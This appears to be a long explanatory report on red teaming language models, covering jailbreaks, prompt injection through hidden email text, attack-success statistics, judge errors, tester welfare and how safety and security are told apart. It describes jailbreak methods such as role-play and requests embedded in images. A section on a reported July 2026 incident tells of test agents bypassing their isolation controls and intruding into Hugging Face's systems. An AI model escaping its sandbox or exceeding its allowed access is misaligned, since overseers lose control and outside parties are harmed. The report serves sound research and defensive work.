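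This exercise had no harm policy. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, and they relied on the testers' judgment. They later asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 transcripts and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original tester on the five-point scale. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Also leaving out the original tester raised it to 0.55, which still means the reviewers often disagreed about whether the assistant had said something bad.

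About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers reused a template that asked for insulting terms for one group after another. Workers were paid per task, so reusing a template was a quick way to earn money. Nobody asked the assistants for malicious code, although the assistants had been trained partly on computer programs. The 35% success rate therefore describes the attacks these workers chose to make and is weak evidence about harms they didn't think of.

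Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the human testers with a model. They tested a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They gave another copy of Gopher the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list, which produced half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, classified each answer as offensive or not.

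The judge flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%. Only about 2% of the generated questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those written by paid human adversaries. The method therefore found many innocent questions that could lead to offensive answers, which people trying to provoke the chatbot were less likely to find.

Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for eliciting offensive answers. The rate of offensive answers rose above 40% in the most aggressive version. But 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. Most of the questions therefore exploited the same weakness, and a developer would learn more from a lower rate across many kinds of question.

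The automated method also couldn't reveal kinds of offence that the judge couldn't detect, even with more questions. For this reason, Perez and colleagues recommended using it in addition to human testing.

### Output testing in 2025 and 2026

Developers now report output tests in system cards, documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, describes single-turn tests, in which the model receives one request and gives one response. The requests cover areas of the company's usage policy, which serves as the harm policy. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of requests that clearly violated the policy. All the tests were in English.

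The card also covers benign requests on sensitive topics. Developers need to test both kinds of request because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Some of the test requests came from real use of OpenAI's products and others from human red teaming.

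Routine testing now also includes longer conversations. A test of single responses could miss a problem that develops gradually. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was about as safe as Opus 4.8 across several turns, but that its responses in some sensitive contexts were longer and more detailed than desirable.

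Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with the claude.ai system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The safety instructions in this prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface without a system prompt. A company that builds the email assistant on Opus 5 would therefore need to test the assistant with the company's own instructions.

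These tests are much more systematic than the 2022 exercises, but developers still choose the policy, the prompts and the judge for their own products. An improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the absolute score, if the company hasn't changed the test. Anthropic changed some of the prompts and added policy areas between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

### What a jailbreak does

A jailbreak keeps the user's harmful goal but changes the form of the request. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many examples of requests it shouldn't fulfil. The model then tends to refuse requests that resemble those examples, and a jailbreak puts the request in a form the model is less likely to refuse.

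Ganguli and colleagues found that their RLHF model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character. The model had learned to be helpful as well as harmless, and the role-play made offensive text seem like the helpful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepted text and images. It usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request was written in an image. They attributed this to insufficient safety training.

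Better models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models generally followed instructions better, and they suggest this can also make a model more likely to follow a jailbreak's instructions. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find, but a developer can't promise that none exists.

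### Harm without an attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a model to give harmful content to a benign user than to give the same content to someone who deliberately defeated its safeguards. Yet most safety research focuses on deliberate attempts.

One case study concerns a chatbot that people might turn to in distress. The testers played someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm, and continued each conversation over several turns. The imagined users wanted help that a good answer would provide, so the testers had no safeguard to defeat.

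A list of prohibited phrases would not help the judge much here, because ordinary dieting advice, for example, could be dangerous for a user who has described an eating disorder earlier in the conversation. Microsoft's testers were therefore working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines. The guidelines contain information for creating realistic scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky responses, and possible harms ranked by severity.

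Such cases have since become standard test categories. Anthropic's June 2026 list of evaluations includes suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and political bias. OpenAI tested Astra on serious situations in which the user never makes an explicit harmful request and the danger comes from the wider context. OpenAI also checked whether the model applied stricter limits to users under 18, so an answer that was acceptable for an adult could fail the test if the user was a child.

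Microsoft's test of an image generator shows that some harms are visible only across many outputs. The testers wrote prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the gender of the people by hand. No sensible rule would prohibit a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary, but if nearly every picture looks like that, the generator is reproducing a stereotype.

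A sample of 50 is large enough to detect a strong bias. A generator that showed men and women as bosses equally often would produce between 18 and 32 male bosses in about 97% of such samples, so a result of 45 would be very unlikely by chance. A generator that showed men 55% of the time would usually stay within that range, so finding a small bias would take many more images. The testers also need a policy on what the proportion should be, such as equal numbers or the actual proportions in the profession.

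Perez and colleagues measured a similar pattern in text. They had their chatbot discuss many groups of people and compared how often its replies about each group were offensive. Replies about some groups were offensive more often than replies about others, a difference that a judge who saw only one reply could not have detected.

Output tests are also limited when the concern is a person's wellbeing, because a judge can decide whether a reply to a distressed user followed the guidelines but can't see what that user did next. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from its longer-term effects on the people who use it. It proposes combining red teaming, which finds possible failures, with field tests, which show how often those failures occur in regular use. Field tests with distressed users would raise ethical problems, so testers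 will probably continue to rely on role-play and expert opinion for the most serious cases.

### Why a clean test can miss rare harm

Suppose testers have 500 independent conversations with the email assistant and find no harmful summaries. The true rate may still be above zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of producing harm, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that all 500 are harmless as (1 − *p*)^500. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, the testers can set the chance to 5%:

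(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.006

If 500 test conversations produce no harmful summaries, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful summaries in a million similar conversations. The actual rate could be much lower, or zero, but 500 tests can't show that.

If all *n* tests are clean, the upper limit on the rate of harm is approximately 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, testers would need about 300,000 clean tests. People can't write and read that many, so a developer who wants evidence about rare harms needs the kind of automation Perez and colleagues introduced. Half a million clean tests would reduce the limit to about six in a million.

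These limits apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. Five hundred rewordings of one question provide much less information than 500 different questions. A failure rate from deliberately difficult requests can't be applied to everyday use. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on about 1.2% of clearly prohibited requests, but most users never make such requests, so a much smaller share of all its conversations would contain harmful responses.

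OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Errors by the judge

The calculation above assumes that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of outputs are really harmful, 10,000 conversations would produce these results:

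| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The reported rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged outputs are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If *t* is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then on average:

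reported rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

The second term dominates when harm is rare, because there are so many harmless outputs to misjudge. If the developers improved the model until only 0.1% of its outputs were harmful, the reported rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.1%, making a tenfold improvement look modest.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

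*α* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives the correct rate of 1%, but the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the testers believed that the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless outputs, they would estimate a true rate of about 1.6%, and if they believed it flagged 2.5%, they would estimate 0.4%. It is safer to have people review every flagged output. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover the ten harmful outputs that the judge passed, so people also need to check a sample of the outputs it passed.

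### When attack success rates can be compared

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls the attack success rate the standard measure in the literature. Researchers use it to decide which model is safer or which jailbreak is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often don't support such conclusions. For a fair comparison, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be measured accurately.

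The number of attempts is a common source of error in comparing attack success rates. The rate is often the share of harmful goals that testers achieved, however many attempts each goal took. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an established method called GCG. However, they had generated one response per goal for GCG and 392 for their own method, from which a program selected the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

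Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a prompt produces a harmful response without any jailbreak. They generated 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, using Llama 2, an older model from Meta, with its word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that an elaborate jailbreak may offer little advantage over repeating the original prompt.

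The same problem affects comparisons between companies. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. A company could accurately publish either figure, so readers can't tell which model is safer by comparing one company's single-attempt rate with another's hundred-attempt rate.

Some prompts in these tests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues intended all 160 of theirs to violate the policies of major providers, but one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly acceptable in two. A model that answered the acceptable ones would appear less safe than one that refused them.

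Judges can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that each produce harm half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, so on average it reports harm rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. In practice, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often scored a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

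Red teaming is still useful when it produces no reliable rate. A single harmful answer proves that a failure is possible, and developers can fix it without knowing how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues direct their criticism at people who use the rates to rank models or attacks.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Better statistics can't resolve a disagreement about the policy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and separated risks on which people may reasonably disagree, such as hate speech, from risks that almost everyone considers unacceptable, such as revealing private information. Of these papers, 69 covered only contested risks, 19 covered only agreed ones, 14 covered both, and 2 covered neither.

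Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong, because researchers spend effort suppressing outputs that may be acceptable in context. They cite Röttger and colleagues, who found models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. But a contested harm can still be serious. People who disagree about the definition of hate speech may agree that a chatbot shouldn't abuse its users. A developer also has to decide which outputs to allow before releasing a product.

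In practice, the company usually decides what counts as harmful. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares this with early social media, when platforms relied on their own employees to judge harmful posts. Those employees did not resemble the platforms' users around the world, and the companies often underestimated harm to women and minorities. Gillespie and colleagues worry that AI developers will repeat this mistake, because they make most decisions about harm privately and outsiders have little opportunity to study those decisions.

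Publishing a detailed policy would show what a score means. A reader could then accept that a model followed the policy 99% of the time and still object to the policy itself. Without one, nobody can tell whether two testers disagree about the facts of an output or about the standard for judging it.

Another objection is that much of the prohibited information can already be found with a web search. "How to build a bomb" is a standard test question, although Feffer and colleagues note that related information appears on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. The reply they describe is that the question tests the safeguard. Developers say their models should not give such instructions, so an answer proves the safeguard failed, even if it contains nothing new.

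This reply justifies the test, but it doesn't show that the model's answer makes an attack more likely. For that, testers would have to show that the answer helps someone more than a search engine would, which requires a test of dangerous capabilities. The objection also doesn't apply to many other harms. An assistant shouldn't insert a slur into a summary of the finance director's mail, even though slurs are easy to find online. A model's answer can harm a distressed user even if similar text exists elsewhere.

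### The need for experts

A judge must understand an output to know whether it is harmful. Some crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study asked the model how to make bombs or methamphetamine. The researchers couldn't be sure that these workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a confident but useless one.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove this difficulty. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations they had to ask specialists to assess content that neither the testers nor a model could evaluate. Models have improved since the paper came out in January 2025, but a developer would still need specialists to check whether a newer judge was accurate.

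Experts also write different tests from crowdworkers. Feffer and colleagues examined six red teaming exercises and found that crowdworkers, who usually had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, which could leave more complex risks untested. Experts had more time and explored their subjects in greater detail, but the company's choice of experts determined which subjects they covered. Gillespie and colleagues note that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and that most of them came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

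Knowledge of a language and culture is also a form of expertise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models were safety-trained only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All three are widely used, so the result may not apply to languages with little training text. Translating English prompts would also miss insults and political sensitivities that have no English equivalent.

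### The strain on testers

Safety testers spend their working days producing material that most people try to avoid. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from content moderation, in which a moderator reads or watches what someone else has made. A tester may have to adopt the perspective and coded language of a white supremacist, persuade the model to respond in kind, record the result and start again.

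In earlier research, testers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some described moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that knowing no real person is on the other side of the conversation may not protect testers. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a character they knew was artificial still showed physical signs of stress. The stress was weaker when the character communicated only through text, which is how most testers interact with a chatbot.

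Ganguli and colleagues reported much better experiences. Their testers generally enjoyed the work, and in an optional survey the reviewers reported few negative emotions. But the testers could choose topics they could tolerate and stop after any task. An employee who has to test for child abuse material every week has much less control. The accounts of serious distress come from interviews and press reports, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

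Other red teams could easily adopt several precautions from Anthropic's exercise. Reviewers saw a preview of each harmful conversation and could skip it, and they could talk to one another and to the research staff in a shared chat channel. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that testers need to be able to disengage and have access to mental health support. Pendse and colleagues look for further methods among people whose work makes similar demands, including actors who play violent characters and war photographers.

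Automation can reduce how much harmful text people have to write, but it also produces far more output for someone to check. If a judge flags 288 responses and only 90 are harmful, a person still has to read all 288 to find them. Companies often contract this work out, and Pendse and colleagues point out that workers who aren't formal employees may lack health benefits that would pay for treatment. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent testers from talking about what they have seen.

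## Rules for separating safety from security, tested on hard cases

Suppose the fraudster's hidden text makes the assistant insult the finance director in its summary instead of stealing her email. The case would be familiar to security testers, because an outsider has used a message to take control of the product, and to safety testers, because the model has written abuse. Which of them should deal with it depends on how you separate safety from security. There are at least four rules for this, based on intent, impact, what needs protection, and whether the failure lies in the model or the wider system.

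### Intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate safety from security by intent. They define safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. They define security as the system's ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under this rule, a chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training has a safety problem, while a chatbot that someone tricks into writing malicious code has a security problem.

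In their analogy, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so she adds a checksum, a short value calculated from the message that lets Bob detect an accidental change. An adversary called Eve could defeat this by changing the message and recalculating the checksum. To stop her, Alice has to calculate the value with a key that only she and Bob know. The damage to the message can be identical in both cases, but only Eve adapts to the defence.

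Whether users intend to defeat a safeguard affects how to plan a test. Distressed users phrase their messages in many ways, but they aren't trying to get past a safeguard, so a large and varied sample of conversations gives a fair estimate of how often the model fails them. That estimate would be of little use against an attacker, who would keep searching for a wording that works.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that a restriction with the same wording can serve security or safety. A rule that the email assistant must ask the director before it deletes anything is a security requirement when the concern is a fraudster and a safety requirement when the concern is the model's own mistakes.

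Intent is harder to use as a test after something has gone wrong. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, Karanikas (2018) reviewed definitions from several industries and objects that many accidents begin with a deliberate action that later turns out to have been a mistake. He concludes that intent can separate safety from security only if it means intending the outcome, not just the action. Investigators don't always follow this rule. They treated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, although the co-pilot caused it deliberately.

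Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. A student who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity intends to defeat the safeguard but not to hurt anyone. This is a security failure if we classify by the intended action, but a safety failure if we classify by the intended outcome. Classifying by outcome would also make the same prompt a security failure when it comes from someone who intends harm, and the developer may see only the prompt. Lin and colleagues put deliberate exploitation under security, but they also say that misuse often involves both safety and security, because it can combine an unintended flaw with a person who exploits it. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use.

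### Impact

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft sort failures by their effects. They put data theft under security and harmful content under safety, whether the tester is playing a scammer or an ordinary user. For other security impacts, they refer to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on computer systems.

The impact rule is easier to apply to a finding, because testers can see what the product did without guessing anyone's motive. However, Microsoft's definition of security also includes attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, which is a method, not an impact. The insulting summary would therefore be a safety failure by impact and a security failure by method. When the testers put illegal requests in images, they recorded the technique as prompt injection and the impact as illegal content. They describe the operation as a test for "responsible AI" impacts, their term for safety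 impacts, so the impact decided the category here.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which describes an approach used at NVIDIA, has a similar problem. Its definition of safety covers behaviour that can harm users or organisations, such as bias and false statements, while its definition of security covers adversarial threats and misuse. An attack that makes a model produce harmful text meets both definitions, because the first is based on the result and the second on the cause.

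Testers may also find a flaw before they know its impact. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' email example, hidden text makes the assistant show the user a malicious link. Clicking the link could let it steal data or install malware, but the same flaw would cause a safety problem if the link led to violent propaganda instead.

### What needs protection

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies a distinction from safety engineering to AI. Safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, including people, nature and property, while security means preventing people or conditions in the environment from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) draws the same distinction, following Bloomfield and Rushby, and proposes separate technical terms for Chinese, in which *anquan* can mean either safety or security. It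 warns that the direction of harm doesn't completely define the two terms.

Khlaaf uses the distinction to choose a method. Threat models suit security because they are designed to protect a system from its surroundings. For harm that the system itself causes, she recommends a hazard analysis, which identifies conditions that could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe each is. For the same reason, she objects to calling tests of harmful outputs "red teaming". The two methods can be combined because an attack on a model may cause it to harm someone, and a hazard analysis can include threats as one kind of hazard.

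The protection rule depends on where the system ends. If the system is only the email assistant, the director is part of its environment, and an insulting summary harms that environment. But *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) defines a system to include its users, the engineering staff and the monitoring around a product. Under that definition, the director is also part of the system, so the harm occurs inside it.

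Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, combine the direction of harm with intent. They were concerned with critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines work together and may use "safety" and "security" differently. SEMA stands for System, Environment, Malicious and Accidental. In Karanikas's summary, security risks are malicious and come from the environment to the system, while safety risks are accidental and go from the system to the environment. Those definitions cover only two of the four possible combinations:

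| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| The environment harms the system | Security: a fraudster steals a mailbox | Neither: a storm cuts the power to the servers |
| The system harms the environment | Neither: a user gets weapon instructions from a chatbot | Safety: an image generator reproduces a stereotype |

Much of AI red teaming concerns the malicious case in the bottom row, in which someone deliberately uses a system to harm other people. Engineers who work on conventional systems, such as power stations, may have had less need to discuss this case because the public can't give those systems instructions.

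Karanikas also objects to the division between system and environment. Some attackers are insiders, such as the two bodyguards who assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984, and a safety event can begin outside the system, as the Fukushima nuclear disaster did in 2011.

### Model or system

Another possible rule follows the usual split between testing models and testing products. A failure would belong to safety if the model alone can produce it, and to security if it also requires the software, data or accounts around the model.

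Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI distinguish these levels but don't use them to separate safety from security. They argue that safety testing should also cover the product and its surroundings, because the same text can be acceptable in one product and harmful in another. For example, a tool for novelists may need to describe things that a maths tutor for children should not. Under the level rule, an unsuitable story from the tutor would be a security failure because the text is only a problem in that product, but hardly anyone would call it that.

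The level rule also makes the opposite error. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can leave a flaw in the model itself. The rule would class this as a safety problem, but Lin and colleagues treat it as a standard security problem. The level of a failure is useful for deciding what to test and who has to fix it, but it is a poor way to define safety or security.

### Seven cases

The table applies the four rules to seven cases. The impact column is based only on the effects of each failure, not on Microsoft's separate list of attack methods.

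| Case | Intent | Impact | Protection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot for weapon instructions | Security | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Hidden text in an email leaks a mailbox | Security | Security | Security | Security |
| Hidden text makes an assistant abuse its own user | Security | Safety | Both | Security |
| An image generator stereotypes people, with no attacker | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
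| A scammer runs phone fraud with a model | Security | Probably safety | Safety | Safety |
| A model reveals personal data from its training set | Depends on the user | Security | Both | Safety |
| An agent under test enters an outside company's systems, though nobody attacked it | Safety | Security | Safety for the developer, security for the other company | Security |

All four rules lead to the same answer in only two of the seven cases, the leaked mailbox and the stereotyped images. The intent and impact rules, which people are most likely to use without saying so, lead to opposite answers in four.

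The weapon instructions are a security matter under the intent rule because the user sets out to defeat a safeguard. Under the other rules they are a safety matter, because the harm comes from what the model writes and falls on people outside the system. A developer could reasonably want security testers to look for new jailbreaks and safety testers to judge whether the instructions would work.

The insulting summary falls under both headings in the protection column, since the fraudster first corrupts the assistant and the assistant then harms the director. Its place in the level column is debatable because a tester could get the same insults by pasting the email into the bare model, but the fraudster can reach the model only through the software that fetches the director's mail.

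Bullwinkel and colleagues built the phone fraud as a demonstration. They wrote a prompt that assured the model no users would be harmed and described ways to persuade a victim. They also connected the model to software that converted its text into natural-sounding speech and the victim's speech into text, so that it could hold a spoken conversation with the victim.

The paper describes the impact as someone falling victim to a scam, with possible financial loss or identity theft. This doesn't fit clearly into either of Microsoft's categories. Identity theft sounds like a security impact, but the victim hands over the information and nobody breaks into a computer. Safety seems the better category because the model produces fraudulent speech, and the testers attributed the failure to insufficient safety training. Under the level rule, the speech software doesn't change the classification because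 it belongs to the scammer and isn't part of the product being tested.

A model might memorise someone's phone number during training and later repeat it. Under the intent rule, this is a security failure if an attacker extracts the number and a safety failure if an ordinary user receives it by accident, although the owner loses the same privacy either way. The impact rule gives a simpler answer, because in both cases private data has reached someone who shouldn't have it. Under the protection rule, the number is part of the data the developer has to protect, but it also belongs to a person in the outside world. Khlaaf identifies privacy as an area where safety and security overlap, including the problem that people may never have consented to a model's use of their data.

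### The Hugging Face incident

The last case is based on an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents bypassed controls that should have isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Their report focuses on how the agents collaborated, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

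Nobody had attacked the agents. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives as a cause of unintended harm, so this was a safety failure under the intent rule.

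That answer treats the agents' actions as a malfunction. If an employee had entered another company's systems to do better on a test, few people would call it an accident just because he wished the company no harm. The agents' actions were also plainly an intrusion from Hugging Face's point of view. Karanikas reports that the engineering company ABB defines unwanted penetration and improper access to confidential information as security problems regardless of motive, which would cover this case.

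OpenAI first called the event a security incident, in a statement headed "Security". By late August it had concluded that the event was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In its technical report, OpenAI plans to strengthen the protection of its research infrastructure and change how it trains and evaluates models. Treating the event as only a security problem might have led OpenAI to repair the isolation without changing the agents' behaviour, while treating it as only a safety problem could have led to better training in an environment that still had security weaknesses.

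### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which makes it harder to classify by attack technique, with jailbreaks under safety and prompt injection under security. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to this usage in the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*.

maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. A prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the developer. A jailbreak is an attack on the safety filters built into a model. Willison chose the name because of the similarity to SQL injection. His test is whether anything has joined the two kinds of text: "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection." Someone who persuades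 a bare model to explain how to build a weapon has therefore not injected anything.

Not everyone has adopted this distinction. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that MITRE ATLAS and OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software risks, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The grouping makes some sense because both techniques manipulate a model through its input. But a company that buys "prompt injection protection" may not know whether it covers jailbreaks. Microsoft also uses both terms in its image test, describing a jailbreak in the title and listing a prompt injection among the techniques.

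*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, explains why neither jailbreaks nor injections are a subset of the other. An attack is a jailbreak if its goal is to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. It is an injection if it works by using the attacker's text to override instructions the model should follow. Making a customer service bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the recommendation isn't dangerous. A role-play that gets prohibited content from a model with no developer instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection.

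*SoK* also notes that some prompt injections use methods from jailbreak research, such as giving the model a persona or telling it not to refuse. The hidden text in the director's email could use a persona to make the assistant abuse her. That attack would be both an injection, because of how it reached the model, and a jailbreak, because of what it made the model write.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates the two more strictly. Let **O** be the set of objectives that an agent may pursue in at least some circumstances, and let *o*₀ be the objective in the user's prompt. The attack is a jailbreak if:

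*o*₀ ∉ **O**

In a direct prompt injection, the user's objective is inside **O** but conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. For example, a company might allow an agent to reveal the company's pricing algorithm during an internal audit but not to customers. A customer who gets the agent to reveal the algorithm has used a direct injection, and this could happen even if the agent refuses everything outside **O**. A request for help with a biological weapon is a jailbreak because no context would make it acceptable. Under these definitions, a request can't be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, although *SoK* allows an attack to be both.

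*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) compares jailbreaks and direct injections, where the commands come from a user who has permission to use the agent, with indirect injections, where they come from someone with no authority over it, such as the sender of an email. A rule based on who gave the command therefore groups direct injection with jailbreaks, while a rule based on whether the attacker overrode an instruction groups it with indirect injection.

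The name of a technique doesn't determine whether a failure concerns safety or security, because one technique can serve many goals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) avoids this problem by recording both the hazard (the kind of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm) and the attack (the method, such as role-play or an encoded request). Testers send a hazardous request unaltered, then send it again with an attack applied, and compare the results to measure how much the attack weakens the model's safeguards. If the model complies with the original request, it has a problem even without an attacker. A similar record would work for the director's email, with indirect injection as the attack and abuse as the hazard.

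### Why agents multiply the disagreements

Classifying a failure as safety or security matters less when a chatbot can only produce text. Suppose the director asks the assistant for a list of old emails she can delete, and it wrongly includes one with a signed contract. She might notice the mistake, and anyone classifying it would probably call it a minor safety failure.

If the assistant can delete emails itself, the same mistake destroys the contract, and the rules no longer agree on how to classify the mistake. Under the intent rule it is still a safety failure, because nobody wanted to lose the contract. Under the impact rule it is now a security failure, because it affects the integrity and availability of the director's data. It is also a security failure under the level rule, because the model couldn't have deleted anything without access to the mailbox. The protection rule gives no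 clear answer, because the system has damaged its own data.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the direct prompt injections of 2022 and 2023 as affecting a single output. Later, indirect attacks could cause lasting changes because systems had begun to act on material they retrieved. An injection that takes control of an agent can lead it to use its tools unsafely, so the same incident may be both a security breach and a safety failure.

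Someone has to test an agent's outputs and tools together, because testing each separately can miss these failures. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can safely create a sensitive image and save it on the user's own computer, and its email tool has many harmless uses, but emailing the image to the wrong person would cause harm. A safety tester who checked only the image might approve it, and a security tester who checked only the agent's permissions might find that it was allowed to send email.

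Intent is harder to identify when several agents work together. Wang and colleagues warn of both malicious agents that manipulate others and failures caused by poor coordination. For example, one agent might mistakenly tell another that the director has approved a deletion. The second agent would then delete her emails, as it would after an injection, even though no person or agent intended harm.

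Requiring the director to approve every deletion in the application itself could prevent both the mistake and an attack. Testers would need to check whether she receives enough information during ordinary requests to spot an error. They would also need someone to try to trick her into approving a harmful deletion by writing emails that disguise it.

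## Company red teams that do both kinds of work

Microsoft has one team that does both security and safety red teaming. Google divides the work among several teams that exchange findings. NVIDIA has a team that combines security and machine-learning skills but focuses on security.

### Microsoft's single team

Microsoft's red team began in 2018 with security testing. In 2023, Microsoft described security testing as one part of a larger red teaming effort based on its AI principles, which included security, fairness and inclusiveness. By January 2025, it was presenting the team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and "responsible AI", or safety.

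By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that the count starts in 2021 and that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its assistants). About three-quarters were systems rather than models alone. Over those years, the operations increasingly focused on safety as well as security.

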